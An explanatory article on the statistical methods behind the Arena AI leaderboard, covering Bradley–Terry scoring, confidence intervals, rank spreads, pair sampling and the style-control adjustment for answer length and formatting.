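# Anastasios Angelopoulos's statistical methods for Arena leaderboards, including style control

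## How Arena votes become model scores

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by users' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting these votes in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. The site was later renamed LMArena, became a company in 2025, and took the name Arena in early 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. Anastasios Angelopoulos helped develop the statistical procedure that turns these votes into one score per model.

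Angelopoulos studied electrical engineering at Stanford and finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024, according to Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026). His research dealt largely with uncertainty, particularly how far one can trust the output of a system whose inner workings are hidden. Profiles by HumanX and Endeavor Greece, both titled *Anastasios Angelopoulos*, list him as Arena's co-founder and chief executive. He did the statistical work with others, and is listed fourth among eleven authors on *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, which sets out the scoring method. He was also a joint lead author of the August 2024 blog post that introduced style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

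### Casting a vote

In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, two models answer a user's prompt. The site suggests no prompts because Chiang and colleagues wanted the questions to reflect the variety of its users. The user can vote at once or keep chatting until they can pick a winner. The choices include either model, "tie" and "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Asking for a comparison avoids the need for a common marking scale, which tens of thousands of strangers would be unlikely to apply consistently.

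A user who gets a model to reveal its name no longer votes blind, so the 2024 system dropped conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company strengthened this check in July 2025 with an AI classifier that detects prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, and the filter removes less than 4% of votes. Another filter removes some repeated prompts, which eliminates about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

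### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

At first the site scored models with Elo ratings, the system long used in chess. Elo gives each player a rating R and predicts results from the gap between two ratings:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

After each game, A's rating moves by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and K sets how fast ratings change. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

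Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, even when the win-loss record is the same. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each model wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then worth about 17.5 points because B has the lower rating, so A ends at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, because they improve and decline. In its *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023, LMSYS, the academic group then running the site, explained that this suits language models badly because most are static, so an old battle is as informative as a new one. The site also has every result in one place, so it doesn't need a method that updates ratings game by game. LMSYS had steadied the ratings by shuffling the battles into 1,000 random orders, but it used the same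 shuffles to measure uncertainty, and the resulting ranges were too wide.

LMSYS replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Bradley–Terry uses the same prediction formula but fits the ratings differently. It gives each language model one fixed strength and finds the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. The order of the votes no longer matters, so two models that have faced only each other and won once each get equal scores. LMSYS found that average ratings hardly changed, but the uncertainty ranges improved because they now reflected how many votes a model had.

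The method still assumes that each model's strength is fixed, and the switch revealed a case that put this assumption in doubt. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4. Once it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the older version, but the mix of users and prompts could also have changed over the summer, and the older version had not been compared with models added after July. LMSYS put it back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well. The method therefore depends on voters as well as models staying consistent, and hosted models can change without notice.

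### The fit as a logistic regression

Chiang and colleagues write the model with natural exponents, using the Greek letter ξ (xi) for strength:

```
P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_n − ξ_m))
```

This rearranges to ln(p / (1 − p)) = ξ_m − ξ_n, where p is the probability that m wins. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. In a Bradley–Terry model, it equals the difference between the two strengths. The log-odds are 0 for an even match, about 1.1 for a three-to-one favourite and negative for an underdog.

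That makes the fit an ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Every battle becomes a row with one column per model. The left model gets +1, the right model −1 and all others 0. The outcome is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. With three models:

| Left | Right | A | B | C | Vote | Outcome |
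|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | +1 | −1 | 0 | A wins | 1 |
| C | A | −1 | 0 | +1 | A wins | 0 |
| B | C | 0 | +1 | −1 | Tie | ½ |

The models' strengths are the regression coefficients, chosen to minimise the total loss over all battles. For a battle with outcome y and predicted probability p, the loss is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], which is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction, so one strength has to be fixed at zero.

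A regression can also take extra columns, which is how style control works. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it converts midway into battles. It found that users in these battles leaned towards the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a column for each bias, so that its coefficient measures the bias and keeps it from distorting the model strengths. For example, a hypothetical left-side coefficient of 0.1 would mean that the left answer wins 52.5% of battles between equal models.

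The published score is a model's strength ξ converted to a more familiar scale by multiplying it by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding a constant. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 70-point lead gives odds of 10^(70/400), about 1.5 to one, or a 60% chance of winning, and a 10-point lead gives a 51.4% chance. In December 2023 LMSYS listed sixteen models, from GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 down to PPLX-7B-Online at 1016. That gap implies a win rate of only 76% for GPT-4-Turbo over PPLX-7B-Online, counting each tie as half a win.

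If each model has a single score, the log-odds of winning must add up along a chain of opponents. In the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4-Turbo beat the June version of GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, and that version beat Mistral-7B in 80%. Adding the log-odds predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Mistral-7B 89% of the time, and the observed rate was 90%. The prediction is less accurate for another chain, in which GPT-4-Turbo beat Mistral Medium 69% of the time and Mistral Medium beat Llama-2-7B 60% of the time. Those rates predict 77% for GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-7B, but the observed rate was 86%.

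That miss may be bad luck, because the 60% comes from only 40 battles. The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random error. For a win rate p over n battles, it is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), here almost 8 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 45% to 75%. At 75%, the chain would predict 87%, close to what happened. Scores have standard errors and intervals too, but Arena needs a more complicated formula for them.

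### Reweighting the battles

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others. In the same data, GPT-4-Turbo met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles and Llama-2-7B in 106. This was partly deliberate, because the site showed closely matched pairs more often so that it would need fewer votes.

Model scores depend on how often each pair of models meets, because one number per model never captures every matchup exactly. If it did, the mix of pairs would affect only the noise in the scores. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A and C split their battles evenly. No three scores can reproduce all three results. If the pairs appear equally often, the best fit puts A 23 points ahead of B. If A and C meet a tenth as often as the other pairs, the same win rates put A 59 points ahead of B.

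The remedy in Chiang and colleagues is to divide each battle's loss by the probability of showing that pair:

```
minimise the sum over battles of (1 / P(pair shown)) × loss
```

Each battle between a pair shown a tenth as often thus counts ten times as much, and A's lead returns to 23 points. The score then targets a uniform mix, in which every pair of models carries equal weight. That target is open to dispute, since a contest between two weak models counts as much as one between the two leaders, but the site's sampling decisions do not change it.

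In July 2025 Arena announced what it called an improved scheme, which weights battles inversely to how frequently they appear. Arena said it was concerned about new models, which start with few votes, and retired models, which can't collect any more. The scheme makes the scores less precise, because chance results in a few rare battles can affect them heavily. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more ties in the rankings, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images.

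### Whose preference the score measures

An Arena score is an average preference over the people who happen to use the site and the prompts they type. A 60% win rate for model A could mean that every user prefers it in six battles out of ten, or that 60% of users always prefer it and the rest never do. The aggregate fit gives the same score in both cases. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, warned that chat prompts might not resemble professional use, and noted that they had studied helpfulness but not safety. The mix of prompts also changes, because the converted chats that Arena began counting in 2026 contain more long queries, hard prompts and coding.

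To check how well voters judge, graduate students at Berkeley re-judged battles for the 2024 paper between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. The paper reports a sample of 160 battles but doesn't say whether that is the total or the number per pair. The reported win rates suggest it is per pair, because 89.4% is 143 out of 160 and no whole number out of 80 gives that percentage.

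Crowd and experts agreed on 72% to 83% of battles, and the two experts agreed with each other on 79% and 90% in the two matchups. Chiang and colleagues took this as validation, but it is weaker support than it looks because both matchups were lopsided. Leaving ties aside, two judges who voted independently but favoured GPT-4-Turbo at the reported rates would still agree on roughly 67% to 75% of battles. The crowd also saw a smaller gap between the models than the experts did. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of battles with the crowd and 89% with the first expert, equivalent to leads of 254 and 370 rating points. Chiang and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the experts mostly to prompts with no single right answer. Agreement between crowd and experts was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than agreement between the experts, and they attributed most of that difference to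 users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The check covered models from 2023 with a wide gap between them, so it offers little guidance on whether crowds can separate two strong models ten rating points apart.

Averaging also hides differences between users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 battles in an early public release of Arena votes. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They concluded that a single leaderboard misleads most users about which model to choose.

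That conclusion probably goes too far. The average user in the sample had submitted 59 distinct queries, and the data covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's battles. A Bradley–Terry fit on so little data is very unstable, and unstable rankings correlate weakly with other rankings, whatever the user's real tastes. The higher Elo figure from the same votes also suggests that noise is the cause, because Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it in small steps, which reduces noise. Gârbacea and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that Bradley–Terry picks up individual tastes that Elo smooths away. They have some evidence that these tastes are real. A model given the topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted that user's Bradley–Terry scores with 12% less error than the average user's scores did, although they tested it on only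 18 people.

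## Confidence intervals, ranks and the choice of model pairs

A model's score would have been slightly different if other people had voted. Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with every score to show how much it could vary, and uses the intervals to work out which ranks a model could hold. The width of the intervals depends on how many votes each model gets, which depends on which pairs of models the site shows.

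### The bootstrap and the sandwich estimator

The bootstrap simulates repeating the whole vote. A program draws 100,000 battles at random from a record of 100,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some battles appear several times and others not at all. It refits the scores to the new record and repeats the procedure many times. A model whose score varies widely across the refits gets a wide interval.

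Chiang and colleagues used a variant called the pivot bootstrap. Suppose a model scores 1100 and the middle 95% of its refitted scores run from 1090 to 1112, or from 10 points below the original score to 12 above it. The original score may likewise be up to 10 points below the true score or up to 12 above it, so the interval runs from 1088 to 1110.

The sandwich estimator needs only one fit. It starts from each battle's residual, which is the outcome minus the predicted probability. A model with a predicted 90% chance of winning leaves a residual of 0.1 if it wins and −0.9 if it loses. Large residuals pull hard on the scores of the two models involved. The estimator combines two matrices:

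```
V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n
```

Here n is the number of battles, G measures how much the pulls vary from battle to battle, and H measures how steeply the average loss rises as the scores move away from the best fit. The diagonal of V holds each score's variance, and the square root of that variance is the score's standard error. The name comes from G's position between two copies of H⁻¹.

The textbook formula for logistic regression is H⁻¹/n, but it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In that case the squared residuals average p(1 − p), G equals H, and the two formulas agree. If the model is wrong, the sandwich estimator still works because it computes G from the observed residuals.

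Suppose, for example, that two models meet 1,000 times, win 300 battles each and tie the other 400. A tie counts as half a win, so here its residual is zero. The textbook formula assumes an average squared residual of 0.25, but the real average is 0.15. The formula therefore gives a standard error of 11 points for the gap between the models, while the sandwich estimator gives 8.5.

The bootstrap would also give about 8.5, because it resamples real votes. With either method, if no set of scores can reproduce the win rates in every matchup, the interval describes the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, and the win rates those scores predict for particular pairs can still be inaccurate.

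### The 2024 tests and the site's own method

Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods on a replay of 213,576 votes from the site. The intervals often looked identical, but the sandwich intervals were more stable, and they were wider with few votes and narrower with many.

A replay can't show whether the intervals contain the true scores, because those are unknown, so the researchers also simulated votes from known scores, with 20 trials per setting. The intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should for every number of models tested, and they widened as that number grew. This was an easy test because the simulated votes came from a Bradley–Terry model. It didn't check whether the sandwich estimator still works when that model is wrong, which is the estimator's main advantage.

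The paper reports that the team chose the sandwich intervals for the site because they were smaller in large samples. But Arena's changelog entry for 23 July 2025 states that the site had used the bootstrap "up until now" and had recently moved to a closed-form equation based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, the theory behind the sandwich formula. Arena found that the old and new intervals matched very closely, so the conflict probably matters little for the published numbers. The intervals widened that month because of reweighting.

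The current code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, an open-source package that runs more than 30 times faster than its predecessor, partly because it no longer needs the bootstrap. The announcement lists the ten leading models in a set of votes released in July 2025:

| Model | Score | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1124.07 | 1117.61 | 1130.53 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1097.88 | 1082.00 | 1113.77 |
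| grok-4-0709 | 1093.34 | 1078.44 | 1108.25 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 1079.39 | 1072.86 | 1085.92 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1078.14 | 1071.33 | 1084.94 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 1074.80 | 1064.55 | 1085.05 |
| deepseek-r1-0528 | 1074.48 | 1067.19 | 1081.78 |
| grok-3-preview-02-24 | 1071.28 | 1063.70 | 1078.85 |
| llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental | 1067.21 | 1059.38 | 1075.04 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1061.26 | 1055.31 | 1067.22 |

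The score of gemini-2.5-pro has a variance of 10.85, so its standard error is √10.85, or 3.29 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 6.46 points, so it runs from 1117.6 to 1130.5. The score of grok-4-0709 has a variance of 57.84, which makes its interval more than twice as wide. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes, so halving an interval's width takes about four times as many votes.

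### From intervals to ranks

The leaderboard gives each model two kinds of rank. The raw rank is its position when models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow, which Arena defines as follows:

```
best rank  = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end
worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end
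```

Among the ten models in the table, grok-4-0709 has a raw rank of 3 and a confidence interval from 1078.44 to 1108.25. Only gemini-2.5-pro has an interval entirely above grok-4's, so grok-4's best rank is 2. Seven other models have intervals that end above 1078.44, though grok-3-preview's does so by just 0.4 points. Grok-4's worst rank is therefore 8, and its rank spread is 2 to 8.

Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this definition counts too many pairs as tied. Among these ten models, o3 has a rank spread of 2 to 9 and gemini-2.5-flash has a rank spread of 6 to 10. These spreads overlap, even though o3's whole confidence interval lies above that of gemini-2.5-flash.

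A model's rank depends on every model's score, so a guarantee about ranks requires all the intervals to contain the true scores at once. A single 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time. If 45 such intervals were independent, all of them would be correct only about 10% of the time.

Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by building one joint region for all the scores. It contains every set of scores whose combined distance from the fitted ones, measured in standard errors and adjusted for correlation, is below a cutoff from the chi-square distribution. With ten models, this widens each interval from 1.96 to 4.11 standard errors on either side. If the ten models above were the whole leaderboard, gemini-2.5-pro's interval would run from 1110.5 to 1137.6 and overlap with those of the next two models, so it would no longer be alone in first place. The joint region gives at least a 95%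 chance, in large samples, that no model's best rank is worse than its true rank. They acknowledged that the correction made the intervals more cautious, and they reported both corrected and uncorrected intervals.

The site's rank spread applies the same counting rule to the ordinary intervals, so that guarantee doesn't carry over. But requiring that two intervals not overlap is already a strict test. If two scores are independent and equally precise, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores is at least 2.77 times its standard error. Two equally strong models would differ by that much about 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% in an ordinary test of one pair. The 22-point gap between grok-4 and grok-3-preview is about 2.6 standard errors, so the rank spread doesn't separate them, although a test of that pair alone would.

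This strictness helps to explain the results of *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), which presents rank intervals with a formal guarantee. The method tests each model against every other and adjusts the threshold for the number of tests. For 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each in a public set of Arena votes, the intervals were identical to the rank spread for 23 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. The ranges for the ten highest-ranked models did not change. The largest change was for claude-sonnet-4, whose range grew from 27–32 to 25–35.

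So the site's simpler rule does well, although the comparison uses only one set of votes. The new guarantee is also weaker than the one in the 2024 paper, because it holds for one model at a time. At a 95% level, about two of the 45 intervals could miss their true values.

Recomputing the ranks in each bootstrap sample and taking their range would be simpler, but the resulting intervals can often miss the true ranks when models are equally good. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations of benchmark scores, such intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for their method.

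With few votes, even a sound method leaves the order of models largely uncertain. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard of October 2026, where the top model's possible ranks ranged from 1 to 29.

### What the intervals leave out

All of these intervals measure how far the scores would move if similar users cast new votes on similar prompts. They don't account for changes in the mix of users or prompts. For example, Arena noted that the converted chats it began counting in May 2026 would tighten the intervals, but those chats also changed the mix of prompts, so an interval can narrow while the quantity it estimates changes. The intervals also don't reflect uncertainty about what a style-adjusted score means.

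Confidence intervals also do not show whether a ranking depends on a few unusual votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They used a quick approximation to estimate each vote's influence on the gap between two models, then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the effect. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

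In the two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets leave large residuals, so each one changes the score more than a loss to an equally strong model would. Reweighting may increase this sensitivity if battles between models of very different strength are rare and therefore get more weight.

The top two models were almost level, which makes the finding less alarming than it sounds. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. But near-ties don't fully explain the finding. When they repeated the search with ranks based on bootstrap intervals, which allow for ties, removing 29 votes, or about one in 2,000, still changed the set of models sharing first place.

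Ordinary intervals also fail when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice inflates scores. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models.

If 50 variants are equally good, the one with the highest score has probably had lucky votes, and its score will be about 2.25 standard errors too high on average. If the errors are independent, its ordinary 95% interval will miss the true score about 72% of the time.

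In its reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and explained that it fades to zero as new votes come in. That size is plausible if each variant has 3,000 votes, since the standard error of its score is then roughly 5 to 6 points, depending on how many battles end in ties, and the expected gain is 11 to 14 points. An equal number of new votes would roughly halve the gain. Arena also rejected a simulated gain of more than 100 points, arguing that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores.

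Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several critics worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own policy. They also disagreed about variants that do differ in quality. Arena considers picking the best one a useful service to developers and users. Singh and colleagues objected that only some developers got to test so many variants, and wanted every result published.

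The bias fades, but it matters most just after a release, when a new model gets the most attention. Arena at first planned to mark scores as provisional only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025, it has tagged every model that it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive.

### Choosing which models to compare

The site can narrow an interval faster by choosing its next battles well. Under the active sampling rule in the 2024 paper, the probability of showing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the standard error of that pair's win rate:

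```
P(show pair a) ∝ √(Σ_a / n_a) − √(Σ_a / (n_a + 1))
```

Here n_a is the number of votes on the pair so far, and Σ_a is the estimated variance of a single vote. If two pairs have equal variance, the rule picks a pair with 100 votes about 31 times as often as one with 1,000. Treating Σ_a as the variance of a single vote simplifies the paper's rule, where Σ_a comes from a covariance matrix of reweighted votes and so also depends on how often the site shows the pair.

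Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated votes, using scores fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win matrix, which lists the win rate for every pair of models, to a precision of 0.2, active sampling needed 4,400 votes and random sampling needed 6,800, or 54% more. For the scores, active sampling needed 16,400 votes and random sampling needed 17,200, only 5% more.

The rule helps the leaderboard scores much less than the table of win rates, because scores combine evidence across pairs. A battle between A and B also helps to place A relative to C, whereas the win rate for A against C depends only on battles between those two. The precision target for the scores was also coarse, at 0.3 in log-odds or about 52 points.

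Singh and colleagues observed daily sampling rates on Arena of up to 34% for models from OpenAI or Google, ten times the highest rate for developers such as Allen AI. They concluded that Arena did not appear to use the active sampling rule, and urged a return to it. Arena confirmed in its reply that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the user experience.

Showing the best models more often narrows the confidence intervals at the top of the leaderboard, where people are most interested in small gaps. It may also keep visitors coming back to vote. However, it leaves more uncertainty about weaker and less familiar models, and gives their developers less data.

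The standard theory behind both kinds of interval assumes that battles are independent, which isn't true when past votes influence the choice of pairs. Sargent and colleagues worked out conditions under which valid intervals are still possible. The site must choose each pair before seeing the vote, its sampling probabilities must settle over time, and every pair must keep some minimum chance of appearing. Each vote also needs reweighting based on its pair's chance of appearing at the time.

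Their method also produces rank intervals that hold for all models at once in large samples. It estimates the gap between every two models and widens the intervals around these estimates by a common factor, chosen so that even the largest error stays within bounds 95% of the time. To narrow the intervals, it adds predictions from an AI judge and uses the human votes to correct the judge's bias. It gives a poor judge's predictions little weight. In simulations, adding the predictions cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

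Arena's leaderboard doesn't fully meet these conditions, because a model can't appear again once Arena retires it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Arena had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. Sargent and colleagues proved that as the chance of showing a pair falls towards zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate improves more slowly than normal, even with a good AI judge.

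## How style control adjusts the scores

More votes make a score more precise, but they don't show why voters preferred a model's answers. In August 2024, the leaderboard didn't match many users' experience of the models. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, tied for sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model, and ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang attributed much of the mismatch to the length and formatting of the answers.

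A model with correct but terse answers can lose to a less accurate one that writes long, attractively formatted answers, so a single score mixes content with style. Style control tries to separate the two by adding style differences to the Bradley–Terry regression.

### The precedent in AlpacaEval

Four months earlier, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar adjustment to an automatic benchmark, and Li and colleagues cited it as a precedent. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate.

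The judge strongly favoured long answers. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its win rate was 50% by definition. Telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%.

Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 42% to 52% across the same two prompts.

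The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with a p-value of 0.07, the increase could still be due to chance. Because Arena's scores were unadjusted at the time, the closer match suggests that length influenced the AI judge more than it influenced Arena's voters, though it may have influenced them too. Dubois and colleagues pointed out that the regression could include extra features for other biases, and Arena's version added features for formatting.

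### Measuring a difference in style

Li and colleagues chose four features. The first is the answer's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The other three count headers, bold elements and lists in Markdown, the simple markup that chat sites turn into formatting. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

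```
style difference = (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)
```

If A's answer has 500 tokens and B's has 520, the style difference is −20/1020, or −0.02. If A's has 20 and B's has 40, it is −20/60, or −0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but a reader would hardly notice it in the first case. If A's answer is twice as long as B's, the value is always 0.33, and it stays between −1 and 1 for any pair of answers. Dubois and colleagues instead divided the raw gap by its standard deviation and compressed large values, so a gap of 20 counted the same for long and short answers.

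Formatting counts are often zero, which affects how the formula behaves. One list against none gives a value of 1, and so does ten lists against none, while ten against nine gives only 0.05. The formatting values therefore depend largely on whether an answer has any headers, bold text or lists. If neither answer uses one of these features, the formula divides zero by zero, and the natural value is 0 because the answers don't differ.

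The last step standardizes each feature, so that one unit equals one standard deviation across battles. For example, if the length feature had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one third, one unit would mean an answer twice as long as the competing one.

### Fitting the models and the style together

Each battle's row in the regression gains four columns, one per feature. With the standardized differences written as z and their coefficients as the Greek letter γ (gamma), the log-odds that A beats B become:

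```
ln(p / (1 − p)) = ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄
```

Each style coefficient γ is the estimated change in the log-odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in that feature. Sports statisticians account for home advantage in the same way, and the software described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* allows such contest-specific effects. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding features among its reasons for using Bradley–Terry.

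The fit estimates the model strengths and style coefficients together, by minimising the same loss as before. Fitting the strengths first, without style, would credit wordy models with wins due to their length. The style-controlled leaderboard uses only the strengths, ξ. Leaving out the style terms amounts to predicting a battle between two answers with the same length and formatting.

Simply comparing wordy models with terse ones isn't enough to estimate a style coefficient. Suppose model A always writes answers twice as long as model B's and wins 60% of their battles. A higher strength for A would explain that record as well as a higher coefficient for length. The whole leaderboard would have nearly the same problem if each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length.

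The estimate therefore depends on battles between the same models in which the length gap varies. Suppose A's answer is one standard deviation longer than B's in half of their battles, and A wins 60% of those (log-odds 0.405). In the other half, the answers are equally long and A wins 54% (log-odds 0.160). The models' strengths are the same in both halves, so the difference of 0.245 in log-odds measures the effect of length. The regression pools such evidence across all pairs of models.

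The fit then uses the coefficient to adjust the scores of models whose style differs on average. Li and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer has e^0.249, or 1.28, times the odds of winning. This is equivalent to about 43 points on the Arena scale.

Suppose one model leads another by 70 points before the adjustment, and its answers are on average one standard deviation longer. If the two models' answers don't differ in formatting, style control attributes about 43 points of the lead to length and leaves about 27. The leading model's predicted win rate falls from 60% to 54%.

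This step assumes that length has the same effect for every model, because all of them share one coefficient. Dubois and colleagues gave each model its own, which allows for differences but is easier to exploit. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to their shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large length coefficients, which limited the adjusted win rate to 12.2%. A single model has much less influence on a coefficient shared across the whole leaderboard.

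A shared coefficient fits poorly if style matters more for some tasks than for others. Arena found in August 2025 that style had different effects in web search than in ordinary chat, and returned the search leaderboard to plain Bradley–Terry scores by default while it studied those effects.

### Which models moved

The original version of LMSYS's post *Does style matter?* includes the coefficients from three regressions. One used all four features, one used only formatting, and one used only length.

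| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. With all four features included, an answer one standard deviation ahead on lists, headers and bold text together gains about 13 points, compared with 43 for an answer one standard deviation ahead on length alone. If the regression leaves out length, the formatting gain rises to about 37 points, probably because longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so the formatting features capture part of the effect of length. Adding the formatting features hardly changes the length coefficient. Li and colleagues concluded that length was the dominant style factor and formatting was secondary.

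The overall ranks changed as follows for six of the twenty models that they listed:

| Model | Before | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| llama-3.1-405b-instruct | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| grok-2-mini-2024-08-13 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| gemini-1.5-pro-api-0514 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| claude-3-opus-20240229 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

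The first four models had shared sixth place with an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which dropped to ninth, so the adjustment spread a five-way tie across ranks 4 to 18. It also removed most of the original puzzle, because Claude 3 Opus went from ten places below GPT-4o-mini to one place above it. But style didn't explain every high rank, since the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed first in all three regressions.

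Li and colleagues also applied style control to the ranking for hard prompts, a category of more demanding questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th. In the post's tables, Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and gained one place on hard prompts, which hardly supports the post's description of a substantial rise.

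Although length has the largest coefficient, it doesn't necessarily cause the largest change for each model. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when the regression controlled for length, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting. Roughly speaking, the adjustment to a model's score is:

```
change in score ≈ −173.7 × sum over features of (style coefficient × model's average z)
```

The average z measures how a model's answers compare with its opponents'. A model whose answers are of ordinary length but have much less formatting than its rivals' will gain mainly from the formatting terms, even though their coefficients are smaller. Claude 3 Opus's ranks fit that pattern. Controlling for all four features put it 10th rather than 8th, which also makes sense because the formatting coefficients shrink once length is in the regression.

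Controlling for length moved the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro up two places, and controlling for formatting moved it down three, as one would expect of a model with fairly short but heavily formatted answers. Controlling for all four features left its rank unchanged. These comparisons are rough, because a small change in score can move a model several places where scores are close together.

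Li and colleagues released the code and the votes with their style counts. LMArena has since added the regression with extra features to its Arena-Rank package.

### Scoring the parts of a system

Extra columns can also stand for parts of the competitors. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) extends the regression to contests in which each side has several components. An AI agent, for example, may combine a language model with a search tool and a software framework that connects them. Each component gets its own strength, and a side's strength is the sum of its components' strengths.

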